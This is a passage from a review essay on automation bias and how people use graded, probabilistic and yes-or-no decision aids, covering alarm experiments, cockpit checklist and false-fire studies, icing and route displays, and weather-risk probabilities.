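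Assuming users could not tell genuine alerts from false ones within a grade, these rates imply that they acted on about 64% of genuine alerts and 34% of false ones with the graded alarm, compared with 70% of both with the yes-or-no alarm. Users of the graded alarm would therefore have wasted much less effort but missed a few more real events. When Wiczorek and Manzey let people check alerts against raw data, they made better decisions about the alerts with either alarm, but checking harmed performance on the second task only for users of the yes-or-no alarm.

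A follow-up added a fourth stage. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk had 44 students decide whether to repair containers of chemicals while also working out orders. Each student saw 100 containers, 30 of them faulty, and had five seconds to respond to each alert. All three alarms were equally good at detecting faults, and each gave 68 alerts. The students knew what share of the alerts at each level were genuine.

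| Alarm | Level | Genuine | Alerts given | Alerts acted on (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | Red | 43% | 68 | 38 |
| Three-stage | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 52 | 12 |
| Four-stage | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 18 | 12 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 34 | 1 |

Students with the four-stage alarm made the fewest wrong decisions, and those with the yes-or-no alarm made the most. With graded alarms, students made fewer unnecessary repairs but did not let through significantly fewer faulty containers. The students had no raw data to consult, so the experiment measured how they acted on advice and could not show whether a graded alarm makes people check more.

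Results from other tasks are less encouraging. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) had students search baggage images for weapons with an aid that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. The yes-or-no version showed "Danger" or "Safe", and the graded version added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. Zhou measured sensitivity, which is how well a person distinguishes bags with weapons from bags without them, regardless of their general tendency to say yes. At 70% and 80% reliability, sensitivity did not differ significantly between the two versions. At 90%, students did worse with the graded version than with the yes-or-no version, and their average sensitivity of 1.87 was well below the 2.56 that the aid would have achieved alone.

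Participants could have matched the aid's accuracy by treating "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe", so they must have overruled it in many cases where it was right. Each reliability group had only six people, so a larger experiment could easily overturn this result.

Bartlett and McCarley (2019) found no benefit from changing the format. In the first two experiments of *No effect of cue format on automation dependence*, a 93% reliable aid gave a yes-or-no judgement plus the strength of the signal, shown as a raw value, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating. In a third experiment, the aid showed its confidence in words, either alone or with a spatial display. Performance was similar in every format, and well below what people could have achieved by combining the aid's advice efficiently with their own judgement. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a Flinders University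 thesis, also reports similar performance with yes-or-no cues and graded ones.

These results probably differ from those of the alarm studies because the tasks were different. Students in the chemical plant had only the alert to go on, so a grade was their only way to tell a good alert from a poor one. People in the signal detection experiments and at the X-ray screen saw the evidence themselves and had to weigh it against the aid's judgement. A grade helps people choose which alerts to respond to, but they don't learn from it how much weight to give the aid when they disagree with it.

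### Misreading the number

In *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, an essay in the US defence magazine War on the Rocks, US military pilot Daniel Eichler and data engineer Ronald Thompson describe a soldier on patrol. His small drone finds three men a kilometre ahead and approaching. An application on his tablet gives them a 59% chance of being hostile, based on their location, activity and appearance. It offers him three options: investigate further, pass the track to a remotely piloted aircraft, or coordinate a strike. Eichler and Thompson suggest that the soldier will read 59% either as a coin toss or as well over half and bound to happen, depending on his temperament and experience.

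Rounding up to "hostile" is the more dangerous misreading. If a strike would be lawful and the only alternative is to hold fire, rounding 59% down to 50% changes the decision only when the right threshold for striking lies between those two figures. Rounding up changes it at every threshold above 59%, including the 80% that applies when a wrong strike is four times as bad as a missed attack. Rounding up also removes the soldier's reason to investigate further, which rounding down would leave in place.

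The four-stage alarm gives some evidence of such rounding. Students acted on all the red alerts and most of the amber ones but almost none of the yellow ones, and Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that they may have reduced four levels to two. However, the students could only repair or not repair, and both kinds of error were penalized equally. Repairing was therefore worthwhile only at levels where more than half the alerts were genuine, so treating yellow like green was the best policy. The experiment shows that people turn grades into a yes or no when they have to choose between two actions. It can't show whether they also forget the uncertainty, as the soldier might when a third option is available.

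A person can also read a forecast as a definite prediction. Eichler and Thompson cite the 2016 US presidential election, in which models gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning. Many people took the remaining 30% to mean that Donald Trump could not win. Eichler and Thompson argue that the same people might consider a 30% chance of surviving cancer well worth fighting for. The comparison is plausible, but they report no test of it. It suggests that a reader's hopes and fears affect whether 30% seems negligible, so a tired soldier and a nervous one could interpret the same score differently.

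A precise number can also act as an anchor, a starting value from which people adjust too little. "59%" looks more exact than "somewhat more likely than not", although the last digit is almost impossible to verify. Telling a true rate of 59% from one of 60% would take about 19,000 outcomes, by the same statistical standard under which telling 80% from 90% took 86. An operator who starts from 59% and then notices that the men are carrying farm tools may adjust by only a few points when the new fact justifies a much larger change.

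In 2009, Spain and Bliss tested how an aid's displayed confidence affects people's judgments in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*. They showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each, followed by the aid's confidence that a target was present. With clear images, students reported a target in 77% of trials when the aid showed 75%, in 52% when it showed 50%, and in 34% when it showed 25%. On clear images without a target, students wrongly reported one 63% of the time when the aid showed 75%, compared with 36% when they had no aid.

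Spain and Bliss compare this to automation bias, but the increase does not prove it. Targets were present in 75% of the trials with a 75% score, so leaning towards "target" was right, and more false alarms naturally followed. Another of their results is better evidence of a misreading. They told some students that the aid was advanced and others that the same aid was obsolete. When it showed 50% over poor images, the first group reported a target in 66% of trials and the second in 53%. Half of all trials contained a target, so a 50% score added no information about the image, but the aid's reputation led students to treat it as evidence of a target.

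Other experiments suggest that people often give an aid too little weight. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes a strategy in which people require less evidence to say yes when the aid has said yes, and more when it has said no, but adjust too little. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* notes that users tend to disregard the advice of imperfect aids even when it might help. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley compared aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable, and found that the two more reliable aids improved performance. They also note that people with an aid fell well short of the best possible results in recent studies.

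The same person can give an aid's advice too little weight in one task and over-rely on it in another. In the signal detection tasks, the evidence is already on the screen, and people give their own impression of it too much weight. A prescriber or a staff officer has to look for the evidence, and an aid's answer may stop them from doing so. If it does, they can over-rely on the aid because they have no impression of their own to weigh against its score.

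### When the 30% happens

In Eichler and Thompson's election example, people also misjudged the forecasts afterwards. When Trump won, critics treated them as failures, although an event with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. This resembles outcome bias, which the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality describes as difficulty in judging a decision accurately once its outcome is known.

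A single miss is weak evidence against an aid that gives probabilities. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that an aid's 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time or 50% of the time. After one miss, the probability that the true rate is 70% falls from 50% to 37.5%. An error is much stronger evidence against an aid that gives definite answers. If the user thinks it equally likely that such an aid is right 99% or 90% of the time, one wrong answer lowers the probability that the true rate is 99% from 50% to about 9%. A user who reads "70%" as a definite prediction will react to both errors in the same way and so lose far too much trust in the forecasting aid.

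The learning process that produces complacency can also produce algorithm aversion. If seeing the aid fail makes an operator rely on it less than its record justifies, they will reject advice that is better than their own judgement. A well-calibrated aid that gives scores of 70% has only about a 3% chance of getting through ten such cases without an apparent failure, so its users will soon see one.

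Aversion may also be harder to unlearn than complacency. An operator who keeps following an aid will eventually see it fail, but one who overrules it and lets a track go may never find out that the aid was right, and so may not regain trust in it.

Careful wording might prevent some of this. Wiczorek and Manzey argue that a warning only indicates that something may be wrong, so users need not count it as an error when nothing is wrong. Consistent with this, people in their study trusted the graded alarm more than the yes-or-no one, even though most of the graded alarm's warnings were false.

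People who lose trust in an aid don't always stop using it. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies of AI advice. Only one, a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately introduced AI errors, and its participants' reliance fell less than their stated trust. One experiment is weak evidence for a general rule, but the result agrees with what Skitka's students did. An operator can complain about an aid after it makes a mistake and still follow its next recommendation, especially if checking that recommendation would take as long as before.

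## Pilots and aids that give definite answers

Writers on automation bias often cite first a cockpit experiment on checklists. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, had crews in a simulator deal with a failing engine using either a traditional paper checklist or one of two electronic versions. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, describe two such versions that NASA built for its simulator. One required the crew to acknowledge each completed item by hand, while the other sensed when an item was complete and marked it automatically. According to Skitka's later description of the emergency, the automated monitoring showed severe damage to one engine while the traditional instruments pointed to the other, and the crew had to decide which to shut down.

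In the usual account of the result, 75% of pilots with an automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional one. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) repeats this account. However, the abstract of the 1992 paper gives no percentages, and later accounts disagree about what the figures measure. The trade publication Aviation Today gave the 25% as a share of pilots and the 75% as a share of crews.

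The difference matters because there may have been very few crews. Degani and Palmer tested their checklists with twelve crews from one airline. If the engine result came from the same twelve, split evenly among the three checklists, then each percentage is based on four crews, and 75% against 25% means three crews against one. If the checklist had no effect and four of the eight crews in those two groups would have shut down the wrong engine anyway, dividing the eight at random would still put at least three of those four in one group nearly half the time. If so, the famous figures describe only a handful of crews and are weak evidence of how often pilots make this mistake.

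Mosier and colleagues also compared crews who performed the steps from memory with crews who followed the checklist. Their conclusion, which doesn't depend on the percentages, was that asking crews to work from memory discourages them from gathering information, and so does giving them a checklist that reports a system's state instead of having them look at the system itself. A crew working from memory relies on habit rather than an aid, so part of the problem was procedural and would exist without a computer.

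### Students with and without an aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) provides much firmer numbers from an experiment with 80 students. Those with an aid missed an average of 2.44 of six unprompted events and followed an average of 3.92 of six false directives. The task made checking about as easy as it can be. Each student watched a screen with four parts. In the first, they used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with a symbol for their aircraft, which took most of their attention. In the second, their aircraft crossed a map, and they pressed a red or blue button whenever it passed a triangle of that colour. The third showed gauges, and students had ten seconds to press the right button when a needle entered a red zone. The fourth showed the aid's messages, which only half the students received.

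The eight flights, each just over eight minutes long, included 100 events. The aid was right about 88, missed six and gave false directives for six. Students could check a directive by looking at another part of the same screen. Yet of the 39 students with an aid whose responses Skitka analysed, only one resisted all six false directives, and 18 followed at least five.

The next table gives average numbers of correct responses. Some of the figures for the twelve failures follow from Skitka's averages by subtraction.

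| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a false directive (no directive for students without the aid) | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Published summaries of this experiment seem to contradict each other. The abstract of the 1999 article reports that students without the aid outperformed those with it, while the NASA report gives the aided students the better overall score. Both can be true, because the first claim holds for the twelve events on which the aid failed and the second for all 100. (The NASA report's discussion also puts aided students' accuracy on the missed events at 65%, but its own average of 2.44 misses in six implies 59%.)

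The aid therefore gained students about eleven correct responses and lost them about six. Whether that is a net benefit depends on how bad each mistake is and how often the aid fails. The benefit disappears if a mistake on an event where the aid failed is about 1.8 times as bad as an ordinary miss. If the aid had failed once in 1,000 events and the students had behaved the same way, such a mistake would have to be about 250 times as bad to cancel the benefit. Shutting down a healthy engine could easily be that much worse than forgetting a radio call, so even a very reliable aid can do net harm if its rare failures concern the most dangerous decisions.

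Students with the aid rated the task as just as difficult as students without it did, and they tracked the target with the joystick no better. If they looked at the gauges less, the attention they saved did not visibly improve their tracking.

### Professional pilots and a false fire message

Students have little training and nothing to lose, so professionals might behave differently. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues published a study of pilots who flew "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials. Aviation Today, which interviewed Skitka, described the group's trials with pilots on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. When the alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire, virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, although the researchers had reminded them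 beforehand of five other indicators of a fire.

The same pilots knew the right procedure but did not apply it. In a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

The pilots' behaviour is easier to defend than those answers suggest. Airline pilots practise engine fires in simulators, where a fire message usually means that an instructor has started a fire. A pilot who recognises the exercise has good reason to believe the message, though that reason would not hold in the air. Aviation Today suggests another possibility, that a pilot who has not been following events closely may assume the computer has noticed something they missed. That would be self-doubt more than faith in the machine. Under either explanation it was still an error, since the pilots had five ways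 to test the message and most evidently either didn't use them or didn't act on what they saw.

The 1998 study also found that pilots were likely to remember cues that had never been there. When explaining their decisions, they reported seeing indications that would have accompanied a real event. A pilot who expects a rising engine temperature may later recall having seen it and sincerely believe that they confirmed the fire. Accident interviews and research questionnaires are therefore weak evidence of whether pilots checked their gauges, because even an honest answer may be wrong.

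Jovchevski and colleagues note that the experienced pilots in the 1998 study were more prone to omission errors than the inexperienced ones. This is consistent with learned carelessness, but it could also reflect other differences between older and younger pilots, such as how they learned to fly.

### A second person, a prompt and a sense of responsibility

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. To test whether a second person helps against a faulty aid, Skitka gave 144 students a shorter version of the same task. Of these students, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed all the buttons. The other helped monitor the screen and did multiplication problems that stood in for a copilot's other duties. The aid again missed six events and gave six false directives.

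Students working alone and in pairs made errors at about the same rate, missing an average of 1.85 of the six events and following 3.25 of the six false directives. If the two members of a pair had checked independently and either could stop a mistake, pairs would have followed only about 1.8 of the directives, because the chance that both people fail is 54% × 54%, or about 29%. An experiment of this size would almost certainly have detected such a large improvement, although it could have missed a small one. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same result in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology*. In a parallel NASA simulator study, crews of professional pilots also made these errors, but no pilots flew alone, so the study could not show whether the second pilot had helped.

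The result from the student pairs shows that adding a person who looks at the same screen, hears the same advice and has other work to do can leave the error rate unchanged. It does not show that a second pilot is useless, because the students were new to the task and had arithmetic to do, while airlines train their crews to challenge each other.

The same experiment tested a prompt and three kinds of instruction. Half the students saw the word "Verify" with every directive from the aid, whether the directive was correct or false. The prompt made no difference to either kind of error. This is not very surprising, because it didn't indicate which directives needed checking.

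Skitka gave three groups different instructions. She told the first group that they could check the aid's directives against the map and gauges, and the second that they must. She told the third group to check every directive, and also explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. On average, the first group followed 3.84 of the six false directives, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. She concluded that explaining the errors reduces commission errors, but that ordering people to verify directives does not. None of the instructions reduced omission errors.

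This evidence for training is weaker than the NASA report suggests. The report's test statistic is about three times as large as its own averages and standard deviations imply. By a rough recalculation, chance would seldom produce the difference between the first and third groups, but it could easily produce the one between the second and third. Explaining the errors may therefore add little to a firm instruction to check. The third group still made the error 43% of the time, even though they had just been told about it.

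The difference between the two kinds of error makes sense because a false directive is an event that can prompt a trained person to check the gauges. When the aid fails to report a problem, there is no such prompt, so a person can catch the problem only by watching the gauges all the time, which is the work the aid was supposed to take over.

Skitka and Mosier's group also studied accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's conduct to someone else. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, a NASA paper, describes one experiment with students and another with commercial pilots. In both, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it and made significantly fewer errors. However, the researchers had tried to make some of the pilots feel accountable, and this made no significant difference to their performance. The pattern among the pilots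 appeared only when the researchers compared them afterwards by how accountable each reported feeling. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, in which case telling less conscientious pilots that they are accountable would change little.

The experiment with 80 students had a similar result and the same weakness. Students who agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" followed more false directives. The correlation was 0.66, which is strong for a questionnaire (1 would be a perfect match). But the students answered after the task, and a student who had followed the aid throughout might well describe it that way.

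### Did they look at the gauges?

An operator who follows a false directive may never have looked at the evidence against it, or may have seen that evidence and trusted the aid more. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. They regard the weak form as a kind of negligence, but the strong form worries them more because the operator gives up their own judgement to the machine.

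Skitka tried to separate the two with a written scenario. She asked 70 students to imagine that they were flying a twin-engined airliner when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, each with a different combination of how reliable the computer was, how reliable the gauges were, and whether the nearest airport was close or far away.

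With both sources in plain view, the students showed no general preference for the computer. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), their average was 0.01. They usually followed whichever source was more reliable, and the distance to the airport made no difference. Individuals varied, and the most common scores were equally mild leanings towards the computer and towards the gauges. Closed-minded students leaned slightly more towards the computer, but Skitka tested about ten personality scales, and one weak correlation among that many can easily arise by chance.

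She concluded that people commit these errors in the simulator because they fail to check other sources before they act. The scenario supports this only indirectly. In it, students had no joystick or time limit, and they were told exactly what the gauges showed and how far to trust them. Students in the simulator could instead have looked at a gauge without taking in the reading, or seen a conflict without having time to resolve it. The scenario does make it less likely that people simply believe computers over instruments whenever the two disagree.

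The 1992 checklist study shows how easily the two forms are confused. Jovchevski and colleagues write that the pilots followed the checklist while disregarding contradictory indicators, which reads like the strong form. But Mosier and colleagues had concluded that such checklists discourage people from gathering information, which is the weak form. The difference matters to designers because a display that puts the contrary reading next to the directive should help a pilot who hasn't looked, but will do much less for one who has looked and deferred to the computer.

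### How far the results carry

We can learn little about airline flying from these error rates. In the experiment with 80 students, the aid failed twelve times in 67 minutes, or about once every five and a half minutes, which no airline would accept. Pilots might make more or fewer errors than the students. Frequent failures should make people more careful, so a pilot whose system has worked for years may check it less than the students did. But pilots also know their aircraft, have trained for emergencies and will die if they get some of these decisions wrong.

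The experiments also come from a small circle of researchers. Skitka writes that earlier studies had repeatedly replicated the basic effect, but the studies she cites for this are by herself, Mosier and their colleagues. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, published in 2026, makes a philosophical argument without new measurements of pilots, and still takes its main evidence about cockpits from the studies of 1992 and 1998. Even so, the finding that people miss more events when they have come to expect prompts is hard to dismiss, because students with and without an aid faced identical events and the difference between the two groups was very large.

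None of the aids in these experiments gave a probability. The students received plain instructions and could refute a false one by checking gauges they knew to be perfect, yet they still followed about two thirds of the false instructions. Difficulty interpreting a score therefore can't explain this over-reliance. The effort of checking can't fully explain it either, because the students only had to glance at the gauges.

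Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, argues that a pilot's main task in a modern cockpit is to notice when one display does not fit the rest. Early pilots judged height and distance from uncertain signs outside the window. Engineers have since removed most of that uncertainty, she writes, and a pilot can rely on the displays as long as they are consistent with one another. She attributes many, perhaps most, errors of judgement in electronic cockpits to a failure to notice inconsistencies.

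Her best-known example is the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. The pilots apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but they entered the figure while the system was in a mode where it meant 3,300 feet a minute. The aircraft descended at almost exactly that rate and hit mountainous terrain several miles short of the airport. The automation followed its setting correctly, and the rate of descent was the sign that the setting did not match the plan.

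The Strasbourg case also shows where the students' task was too simple. Each of their gauges always meant the same thing, whereas a number on a real flight display can mean different things in different modes, and some of the relevant data may be on another page of the screen. Checking a definite statement can therefore take analysis, even when every instrument is accurate.

These experiments cannot show whether a probability would have made the students more or less careful, because no group received one. To find out, researchers would have to keep the gauges and planted failures the same and add a probability to the directives for some students. That probability would also have to vary from one directive to the next. Since 94% of the directives were correct, an aid that displayed "94%" beside each one would be perfectly calibrated on average, but it would give students no more help than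 the word "Verify" in deciding which to check.

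## Pilots and controllers with uncertain or graded information

Pilots have much less to check for ice than for an engine fire. Ice changes how an aircraft flies, but ordinary gauges don't show by how much, and the crew often cannot see the tail. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, surveyed pilots at nine regional airlines. Of the 386 who answered (about 6% of recipients), 93% relied mainly on looking for ice. Pilots look only when they already suspect ice, and an autopilot can hide the effects of ice by correcting for them.

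Ice can make either the wing or the tailplane stall, and the two stalls need nearly opposite responses. After a wing stall, the pilot should lower the nose and add power. After a tailplane stall, the nose drops, and the pilot should pull back and raise the flaps. Pilots tell the two apart mainly by whether the shaking comes through the airframe or the controls, and close to the ground they have only seconds to judge.

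### Where the ice is, or what to do about it

Bragg's group was designing a system to estimate the effect of ice from the way the aircraft responds. Nadine Sarter, who led the work on its displays, tested two ways of presenting the estimate to 27 commercial pilots in a moving simulator. Each pilot flew 20 approaches: eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tail and four without ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond. Each display was right 70% of the time.

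Pilots with either display did better than unaided pilots when the information was right, and worse when it was wrong. In one comparison from Bragg and colleagues, pilots stalled on 30% of approaches without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. If those rates held throughout, an aid that was right 70% of the time would produce stalls on about 39% of approaches, which is worse than no aid. It would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the stall rate without an aid. This calculation assumes that the approaches with wrong information were otherwise no harder than the rest.

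Wrong information did the most harm when the display told the pilot what to do, and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. A pilot who reads "tail ice" on a status display still has to choose a response, and may notice while choosing that the aircraft's shaking does not fit, whereas a pilot given a command can skip that step. The status display reduced the harm but did not eliminate it, because a pilot who believes the wrong ice location will also choose the wrong response.

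Bragg and colleagues recommend command displays for urgent problems such as a stall, and status displays where a wrong action would be very serious or the pilot has more time. In the case they tested, a stall on approach, the problem is urgent and a wrong action would be very serious, so their advice supports both kinds of display. The pilot needs some sign of whether this particular message is one of the 70% that are right or the 30% that are wrong.

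### A confidence display for icing

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a continually updated display of a decision aid's confidence in its current ability to do its job. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, using a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle icing. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other also saw the confidence display.

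Confidence in this sense is separate from the severity of the ice. A system can report a little ice with high confidence, or a lot of ice with low confidence. The interface that Bragg and colleagues had sketched earlier shows where the ice is in one part of the screen, how icing has developed over time in another, and the system's current reliability in a third.

The network's reliability can vary during a flight because it infers ice from changes in how the aircraft flies, and other things can cause similar changes. Bragg and colleagues found in simulations that the effect of sinking air in atmospheric waves 8 to 24 kilometres long can resemble the loss of performance from ice. In their flight tests, turbulence appeared to distort the measurements. A useful display would show lower confidence in such conditions.

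Pilots who saw the updated confidence had fewer icing-related stalls than pilots who knew only the overall figure. They also estimated the system's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. The difference in stalls was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce such a difference, but significance does not show how many stalls the display prevented.

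The reversals are the most informative result, because trying a response is one of the few ways a pilot can check a claim about ice. Suppose, for illustration, that the right response stops the shaking within a few seconds 90% of the time, and the wrong one 10% of the time. If the pilot follows the aid and the shaking continues, the odds that the aid was right fall by a factor of nine under Bayes' rule.

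| Chance that the aid is right, before the pilot responds | Chance that it was right, if the shaking continues |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 70% | 21% |
| 95% | 68% |

A pilot who knows only that the aid is right 70% of the time should reverse in every such case. A pilot with an accurate display should reverse if it showed 50% but persist for longer if it showed 95%. But if the display wrongly shows 95%, a pilot who believes it will persist with the wrong response for longer than one who knows only the average. McGuirl and Sarter's result therefore supports displays that show low confidence when the aid is wrong, but it does not show how pilots would cope with a display that still shows high confidence in those cases.

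The confidence display may also have helped simply by reminding pilots that the system was fallible, but this is less likely because the word "Verify" beside every directive made no difference in Skitka's experiment. The confidence display, unlike that prompt, changed from moment to moment, so pilots could use it to judge on which approaches to doubt the system. In the laboratory studies where the format of a cue made no difference, participants had the evidence on the screen. In icing, the evidence is faint and the pilot is busy, so a good score can add more.

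### One route or many

Sarter's comparison of status and command displays has a parallel in navigation. In *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight* (Friesen, Borst and colleagues, 2022), eight pilots each used three displays to fly a simulated helicopter between waypoints, avoiding bad weather and using as little fuel as possible. The plain map showed the helicopter, the next targets and the bad weather. The advisory display added one recommended route. The third display left the choice to the pilot, but highlighted every safe turning point and drew ellipses to show how many kilometres a turn at each point would add.

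Friesen and colleagues created two situations that the algorithm behind the two advanced displays handled badly. In one, the shortest route ran through a gap between two areas of weather and needed two turns. The algorithm considered only routes with a single turn, so it recommended a detour around both areas. In the other, a new area of weather appeared on the map but not in the algorithm's calculation, so the recommended route ran straight through it.

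| Situation | Best choices with the plain map | With one recommended route | With the range of routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gap that needs two turns | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| New weather missing from the calculation | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Total | 14 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

The advisory display showed everything the plain map did, so the pilots who missed the gap had the same evidence as those who found it. The difference between displays was statistically significant in that situation, but it was not significant with the new weather after correction for the number of tests.

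The four pilots who chose badly in the second situation could see that the recommended line crossed bad weather, and they did not fly through it. They kept to the line's general direction and added a detour, although the shorter way around the weather was on the other side. Friesen and colleagues suggest that the visible line had primed the pilots, acting as an anchor even though they knew it was wrong. This error is subtler than following a false directive, and a study that counted only entries into bad weather would have missed it.

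The poor choice of route also affected safety. Of the seven pilots whose fuel estimates Friesen and colleagues analysed, three overestimated how far they could get past the new weather when they had the advisory display, compared with one with the range of routes and none with the plain map. The advice was valuable in the course without new weather, a situation its designers had planned for. There, pilots with the advisory display never wrongly expected their fuel to last to the end, while those with the other displays did so several times.

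Despite these results, the pilots liked the advisory display best, especially when new weather had made its advice wrong. They found the range of routes hard to learn and tiring to use, and they made no more good choices with it than with the plain map. An airline that chose a display by asking its pilots would probably pick the advisory one, which led to the worst decisions.

None of the displays showed a probability, but the experiment indicates when one would not help. An algorithm without data about a storm would calculate the same confidence in its route as before the storm appeared. It would also assign full confidence to the best single-turn route, because it never evaluated routes with two turns. In both situations the pilots had the information needed to correct the aid, and a high score beside the recommended line could have made them less likely to use that information.

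### When two weather pictures disagree

Pilots have long worked with uncertain weather information, but have seldom been given a number for the uncertainty. An airliner's own radar scans the sky ahead, and crews can also receive images from NEXRAD, a US network of ground-based weather radars. These images cover a much wider area but can be up to 14 minutes old, according to *Effects of Probabilistic Flight-Route Risk Estimates for Enhanced Decisions (FRREED)*, a Georgia Institute of Technology thesis (Parmar, 2020). An aircraft flying at 140 knots covers about 33 nautical miles in that time. The US Federal Aviation Administration advises pilots to stay at least 20 nautical miles from hazardous weather, so an old image can hide an error larger than the safety margin.

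Bliss, Fallon and colleagues (2005), in *Reactions of Air Transport Flight Crews to Displays of Weather*, had 15 two-pilot crews fly a simulated route with onboard radar and ground-based weather images, and varied whether the two agreed. Crews were cautious and often chose to go around the weather. When the images conflicted, they trusted the onboard radar more but used the ground-based image to understand the wider situation. Using both this way is reasonable, since each image can be accurate for the moment the radar made it.

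A later survey, *An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts*, asked 108 airline, corporate and private pilots about conflicting information they had encountered in flight. Conflicts about weather were the most common, typically between a certified instrument in the panel and an uncertified application on a tablet. Most pilots trusted and acted on the certified source. Their reasons included its accuracy, how recent its data were, and their training and legal duty to use it.

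The pilots also gave a reason unrelated to trust, which was that the certified source had shown the more dangerous situation. A pilot who follows whichever source shows more danger has a low threshold for acting, which makes sense when a detour uses some extra fuel and a thunderstorm can break up the aircraft. However, these are the pilots' own accounts, and the cockpit studies of the 1990s found that pilots can sincerely misremember which indications they saw.

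Disagreement between two sources can partly replace a confidence score, because it marks a particular case as doubtful without anyone calculating a probability. Agreement between the tablet application and the panel is reassuring only if they do not both use the same ground radar.

A single detailed image has the opposite effect. Parmar cites an experiment in which pilots with high-resolution radar images looked at them for longer and were more likely to continue into worsening weather than pilots with coarse ones. They believed they could fly around or between the storm cells, and 53% of the pilots in the experiment came closer than 20 nautical miles to the hazardous weather. When an image is sharp, pilots can mistake where the rain was ten minutes ago for where it is now.

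### A probability for the route

Parmar tested an aid that turned a radar image into a probability. Participants saw a storm and a planned route, and had to decide whether the route would stay at least 20 nautical miles from hazardous weather for the next 45 minutes. In half the trials, they had to choose between two routes. Some participants had only the radar image, while the others also saw the probability that each route would come too close at least once, for example 69% for one route and 29% for another.

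Giving pilots a single risk figure for the whole route spares them a calculation that nobody could do in the cockpit. Suppose each of three stretches has a 20% risk of bad weather. If the risks are independent, the chance of meeting bad weather on at least one stretch is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If one storm will block either all three stretches or none, the chance is only 20%. Storm cells influence each other, so the true figure usually lies between these values, and finding it takes a weather model.

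Parmar measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The score penalises poorly calibrated forecasts as well as calibrated but vague ones, such as giving every route the same average risk.

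She used past storms, so she knew how each had developed and could build aids of any accuracy. The weakest matched what forecasters could achieve at the time, the middle one was about the best she thought possible in the near future, and the strongest was probably out of reach. She then scored participants on how confident they were in each decision and whether it was right. The results come from 324 students. Twenty-one pilots also took part, but only two were given only the radar image, too few for a comparison.

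| Aid | Brier score of the aid | Brier score of the students |
|---|---|---|
| Radar image only | – | 0.24 |
| Accuracy of current forecasts | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Best accuracy likely in the near future | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Accuracy probably out of reach | 0.04 | 0.14 |

Without a probability, the students did barely better than someone who always answers 50%. The aid that was as accurate as current forecasts reduced their error by only about 8%, compared with about 41% for the strongest aid. Parmar concludes that performance with current forecasts would not be acceptable. The accuracy of the probability mattered most, and displaying one had little value in itself.

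The students also relied too little on the aids, as participants did in the signal detection and baggage screening experiments. On a decision about one route, a student who followed the aid's percentage and stated it as their own confidence would have matched the aid's Brier score. With the strongest aid, the students scored 0.14, when copying it would have brought them close to 0.04.

Practice reduced the waste. The students first made 20 decisions, seeing the outcome after each one, and then followed ten storms through four decisions each. The average score improved from 0.18 in the first phase to 0.12 in the second with the strongest aid, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 with the radar image alone. The second phase used different storms, and easier cases may explain some of the improvement, but all groups saw the same storms and the group with the strongest aid improved most. Within each storm,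 however, decisions got worse from the first to the fourth. Parmar thinks this may be because students saw the storm's recent movement only before the first decision and learned the outcomes only after the last.

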